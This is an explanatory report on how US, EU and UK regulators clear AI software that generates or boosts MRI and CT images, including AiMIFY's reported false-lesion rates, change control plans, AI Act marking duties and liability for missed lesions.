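No network that generates a missing brain sequence for diagnosis appears to have FDA clearance yet. Subtle Medical won a $2.3 million grant from the US National Institutes of Health to extend SubtleSYNTH's technology to brain and musculoskeletal imaging in future releases, AuntMinnie reported. When the company launched a package including SubtleSYNTH after February 2025, the product was still available only for STIR images of the spine, according to AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical gets FDA clearance, launches MRI software suite*. In June 2026 the company announced its eleventh cleared product,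 which reduces noise in CT images (Subtle Medical, 2026).

A buyer cannot tell from a product's code whether the software generates synthetic images. SubtleSYNTH, which does, has the same main code, QIH, as SubtleHD, which only sharpens and denoises acquired images. The "indications for use" statement in the clearance documents is more informative because it names the input, the output and the body part.

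| Product and clearance date | What the software produces | Cleared use |
|---|---|---|
| MRCAT Brain, January 2020 | CT-like images from MRI, with the help of a network | Radiotherapy planning for brain tumours |
| SubtleSYNTH, July 2024 | STIR images from T1 and T2, by a network | The spine |
| AiMIFY, August 2024 | Contrast-enhanced T1 images with stronger enhancement, by a network | The brain, after a standard dose of contrast agent |
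| SyMRI with 3D images, December 2024 | T1 and T2 images computed by formula | The head, read together with an acquired FLAIR |
| syngo.via RT Image Suite VC10, March 2026 | CT-like images of the brain and pelvis, by a network | Preparing radiotherapy |
| NextMR, October 2026 | 3D images of bone from MRI | Showing the lower spine and sacrum |

Physics-based images are the only ones in the table with explicit permission to replace acquired brain sequences in diagnosis. The indications in Innolitics's copy of the SyMRI record allow three-dimensional T1 and T2 images to replace conventional ones if the radiologist also has a conventional three-dimensional FLAIR. The FLAIR requirement makes sense given the false bright spots that readers in Lucerne reported on computed FLAIR images. The two-dimensional version may be used only with at least one conventional sequence.

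### Contrast boosting and the false lesions in its test

AiMIFY is the cleared product closest to virtual contrast in the brain. Its network compares T1 images from before and after a standard contrast injection and strengthens the difference. Its predicate was SubtleMR, Subtle Medical's noise-removal program, which also runs inside AiMIFY. The company had never tested SubtleMR on images that another network had already altered, so it repeated the validation on AiMIFY's output.

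The company tested AiMIFY on 95 brain examinations, 57 of which showed lesions. Percentage enhancement more than doubled on average, and three neuroradiologists rated the lesions' contrast, borders and inner structure as significantly easier to see. The test did not measure sensitivity, because the neuroradiologists did not have to find lesions without knowing where they were. It also did not measure how the software would perform when a reader has only the boosted image.

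The readers also looked for false lesions, and these were common. In 27% of cases the boosted images showed at least one. The company graded the effect on diagnosis:

| False lesions on the boosted image | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Present, no effect on diagnosis | 4% |
| Present, minor effect | 9% |
| Present, major effect | 14% |

False lesions with a major effect occurred in 14% of cases. AiMIFY alone caused them in 4% of cases, poor input images in 2%, and both together in 8%, so the software contributed to a serious false lesion in about one case in eight. But in every case, all three readers considered the standard contrast-enhanced image good enough to expose the false lesion.

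This safeguard explains how the FDA could clear AiMIFY despite such a rate of false lesions. The product adds an image to the acquired contrast-enhanced scan, which the radiologist can always check. With virtual contrast made without an injection, there would be no such scan to check. If it produced false lesions as often, the radiologist would have to rely on the unenhanced sequences or order the injection.

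The company also reports that it validated the software for lesions between 1.23 and 7.08 cm³ "with 95% CI". These figures appear to be a confidence interval for the average lesion volume rather than a range of sizes. A lesion of 1.23 cm³ is about 13 mm across, whereas the smallest lesion in the test, at 0.02 cm³, was about 3 mm across. Lesions under 1 cm³ looked more enhanced after processing, with an average score of 3.57 out of 4 compared with 2.71 before. The scores do not measure how many small metastases readers would have missed.

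### CT images computed from MRI

Networks that turn MRI into CT-like images received clearance years before SubtleSYNTH did. Radiotherapy planning software uses a CT scan to determine how strongly each tissue absorbs radiation. Philips's MRCAT Brain estimates this from a T1-weighted MR scan instead. Its network outlines the bones, and further steps assign each voxel a CT value based on the fat and water signals.

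The FDA cleared it in 2020 without a clinical trial, according to Innolitics' *MRCAT brain*. Philips calculated the radiation dose each patient would receive, once using the synthetic CT and once using a real one, and compared the two by gamma analysis. For a point $r$ in the patient,

$$\gamma(r)=\min_{r'}\sqrt{\frac{|r'-r|^2}{(2\text{ mm})^2}+\frac{\big(D_{syn}(r')-D_{CT}(r)\big)^2}{(2\%)^2}}$$

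where $D_{syn}$ and $D_{CT}$ are the doses planned with the synthetic and the real CT. A point passes if $\gamma\le 1$, which means that a sufficiently similar dose occurs close enough to it. Philips's criterion was a 98% pass rate inside the target volume.

Diagnosis has no equivalent of this test. In radiotherapy planning, doctors can state how large a dose error they will accept, and a small mistake in one voxel hardly changes the beam's total absorption. A lesion missing from the synthetic CT also matters less, because doctors outline the tumour on the MR images. The clearance limits MRCAT Brain to estimating absorption for planning, and nobody has tested whether radiologists can use its output to find skull fractures. The software checks that the scan covers the right area and that the body's outline on the synthetic CT matches the MRI, and it allows only one set of scan settings.

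Varian's program, which the FDA cleared in March 2026, is likewise used to prepare radiotherapy. It can also outline brain metastases on MR images, but only those a doctor has already diagnosed.

NextMR comes closer to diagnosis. Its maker, MRI2CT, announced FDA clearance in October 2026 for showing the bones of the lower spine and sacrum in three dimensions from an ordinary MRI examination. The images are ready in under a minute, according to the company's announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News as *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (2026). MRI2CT's chief executive describes an MRI-only workflow as a vision for the future. The clearance covers the display of bone and does not establish that surgeons never need a CT scan. It does not extend to the head.

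### Changing the software after clearance

A manufacturer that retrains its network on new data normally has to submit a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or alters the intended use in a major way. Since 2022, section 515C of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them, and what effect it expects them to have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

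The FDA (2025) cleared SubtleHD with a plan for future changes. Any change that departs from the plan and could significantly affect safety needs a new submission, and selling the changed product without one is illegal. The plan contains a single change, which adds more levels of noise reduction and sharpening. Subtle Medical must repeat the original tests on the same data, with stricter pass marks for the new levels. It must also fix the network's parameters before release, so the software cannot keep learning in the hospital.

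AiMIFY's plan is far broader. It allows the company to extend the software to more contrast agents, infants and children, further diseases and more scanner models. It also includes an optional step that dims blood vessels, because readers had judged that prominent vessels could affect the diagnosis in 11.6% of the boosted images, compared with 3.5% of the standard ones. A filter that dims vessels might also dim a small round metastasis, so the plan requires tests on lesions that resemble vessels. None of the changes may alter the indications for use, the cautions or the pass marks.

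Repeating a test on the same patients has a weakness. Suppose that a new version has a 5% chance of passing by luck although it is no good, and that the company tries ten versions whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{10}=40\%$$

Versions of a real product resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but the old test set still cannot reveal faults in diseases it did not include. Every change that widens the product's use should therefore be tested on new patients. The plans for both products require release notes, which hospitals can use to tell when extra comparisons with the real scan are needed.

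The FDA's letter for SubtleSYNTH mentions no change control plan. A significantly retrained version would need a new 510(k), as would a version for the brain.

### FDA guidance on AI and generated images

FDA guidance is not binding, but manufacturers usually follow it. The agency finalised its guidance on change control plans for AI in December 2024. In January 2025 it published a draft on AI-enabled devices in general, covering them from design to use in hospitals. The draft recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report results for relevant patient subgroups, tell users about the software's limits and plan how to monitor its performance after sale. A final version may since have replaced it.

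These documents set no standard for images of a sequence that the scanner did not run. The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI in November 2024, and the agency's scientists have since written about measuring hallucinations, as Granstedt and colleagues did. Neither sets a required number of test cases or a limit on invented lesions. Until a standard exists, the interchangeability studies for SubtleSYNTH are the most relevant precedent, including their generous 10% limit.

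Once a device is on the market, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals must report device-related deaths and tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. This system works well for a broken injector, but a metastasis missing from a synthetic image will go unreported unless a later scan exposes the error and a doctor traces it to the software.

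### When the software depends on a lower drug dose

AiMIFY's clearance covers only images taken after the standard approved dose of contrast agent. Its developers compared the improvement it produced with the improvement from low-dose to regular-dose images in their training data. This suggests that the network learned to turn low-dose images into full-dose ones, and that Subtle Medical then applied it to full-dose images to imitate a higher dose. If so, the cleared use is an extrapolation from the training task, which the clearance does not cover.

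The reason is probably drug law. A contrast agent is a drug, and its label states the dose that its trials supported. Marketing software that requires a quarter of this dose also involves a claim about the drug, since the images are useful only if the small dose and the software work together. US regulations treat a drug and a device sold separately as one combination product if both are necessary for the intended effect and the label of the already approved product would have to change, for example because of a significant change in dose. The FDA then assigns the review to one of its centres, which consults the others.

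Federal law also allows the FDA to clear an imaging device that uses a contrast agent differently from the agent's label, if the FDA finds that the difference does not harm the agent's safety or effectiveness. For a reduced dose, effectiveness is harder to show than safety, because readers missed many small lesions on images generated from a quarter or a third of the dose.

Subtle Medical designed SubtleGAD, a product of this type, to reduce the gadolinium dose by 90%. The company describes it as investigational on its page *SubtleGAD™*. In October 2025 it announced that Bayer had chosen to extend their collaboration into the next phase of clinical development. Bayer sells contrast agents, so it could apply for a change to a drug's label, which a software company cannot do alone.

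A drug company can also lower the contrast dose without any software, as Bayer did with gadoquatrane (Ambelvist). Its approval covers adults and children, including full-term newborns, according to Imaging Technology News' *Bayer’s Ambelvist Receives FDA Approval for Contrast-Enhanced MRI* (2026). Gadoquatrane's low dose is its standard approved dose, so AiMIFY's indication, read literally, would cover it. But AiMIFY was cleared almost two years before gadoquatrane was approved, and under its change control plan the company still has to test additional contrast agents. Before combining the two, a hospital should ask whether that testing has included gadoquatrane.

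Doctors in the United States may inject less than the labelled dose of contrast agent if they judge this right for a patient, because the FDA does not regulate individual prescribing. They could then process the scan with AiMIFY, but the manufacturer may not promote this use, and doctors would have no FDA-reviewed evidence that the processed scan shows what a full dose would have shown.

### The European Union

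European manufacturers put a CE mark on a device to declare that it meets EU law. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, a notified body (a private organisation approved by a national authority) must assess the manufacturer's evidence.

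The risk class of software that generates synthetic images depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer declares. EU guidance places software that diagnoses acute stroke from images for treatment decisions in class III. A network that generates FLAIR images for deciding on thrombolysis carries a similar risk, since an error could lead to a fatal bleed. However, its manufacturer might argue that the image only informs a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. A hospital should ask which class the manufacturer chose and why.

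Both of Subtle Medical's products that generate or boost images have a CE mark. The company describes the package containing SubtleSYNTH as CE-marked, and AuntMinnie's *Bracco, Subtle Medical secure CE Mark for AiMIFY software* reports a CE mark for AiMIFY in the brain. European buyers can learn less from public documents than American buyers can, because the EU regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, while the FDA publishes a summary of almost every 510(k). The figures on AiMIFY's false lesions are public because of its FDA application.

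The regulation also allows hospitals to make and use their own devices, but they must have a quality system, keep documentation and justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. A university hospital could use this rule for a virtual contrast network that its own researchers built, but it could not pass the network on to another hospital. The university hospital would have to do the testing that a notified body otherwise expects from a company.

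The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, which is the case for nearly all diagnostic image generators. The manufacturer must then also use suitable and representative training data, keep records, state the system's accuracy and enable people to oversee it. Hospitals' duties include following the instructions and monitoring how the system performs. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices.

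Even then, a product already on the market by that date only has to comply once its design changes significantly. The Act also has a provision similar to the American change control plan. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer specified during the first assessment do not count as substantial and do not require a new assessment.

The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply to these devices directly, but only as far as the EU wrote them into its medical device rules.

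### Does the duty to mark AI-generated images cover a FLAIR scan?

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic images to mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. This duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so the postponement of the high-risk rules to 2028 does not affect it. It was due to take effect in August 2026, with a short extra period for older products.

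The legislators were thinking mainly of deception and misinformation, but the wording has no exception for medical images. A synthetic FLAIR image is generated by AI, so the duty very probably covers it. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. This exemption could cover a program that removes noise from an acquired scan. It is much less likely to cover a network that generates a sequence the scanner never ran, and contrast boosting falls between the two.

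The DICOM field for synthetic data would be the natural place for the mark, but it would not survive copying, and the Act calls for marks to be as robust as is technically feasible. A watermark hidden in the image would survive copying, but it changes brightness values, so a manufacturer would have to show that the changes neither hide a faint lesion nor distort measurements. A written label on every slice does not by itself meet the requirement for a mark that software can read.

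If the proposed revision moves medical devices to the other part of the list, the marking duty would no longer apply to high-risk devices under the Act's current wording, and hospitals would have to rely on the purchase contract instead.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which follow older EU directives. These rules place some diagnostic software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to place more software in higher classes. Under transitional arrangements, Great Britain also accepts devices with the European CE mark without a separate assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

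### Who is liable for a missed lesion

FDA clearance does not determine who is liable when a synthetic image hides a tumour. The FDA states in its letters that it does not evaluate information about contract liability warranties. In the United States, a patient could sue the radiologist or hospital for negligence, the manufacturer for a defective product, or all of them. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval of a class III device blocks many claims under state law, but it reached a different result for 510(k) clearance, which concerns equivalence to an existing device rather than safety. The maker of a cleared image generator therefore has less protection from lawsuits than the maker of a device with premarket approval, such as a heart valve.

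The usual test for a radiologist is whether a competent colleague would have acted the same way. Using the software outside its cleared purpose, such as running a spine network on a brain, or ignoring a lesion visible on the acquired images would be difficult to defend. If the lesion appeared on none of the images, the case against the radiologist is weaker, and scrutiny shifts to the department's decision to stop acquiring the sequence and to the manufacturer's claims.

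In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under the new directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient. National law still governs medical negligence. In Britain, it is less clear whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so a negligence claim against the hospital may be more practical.

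Wherever the case is heard, the patient has to show that a scan that was never acquired would have revealed the lesion. Experts would have to infer what it would have shown from a later examination and the lesion's likely growth. The hospital can preserve evidence by archiving the input images, the synthetic image and the software's version number. With a diffusion model, it should also keep the starting noise, because otherwise nobody can reproduce the image the radiologist saw.
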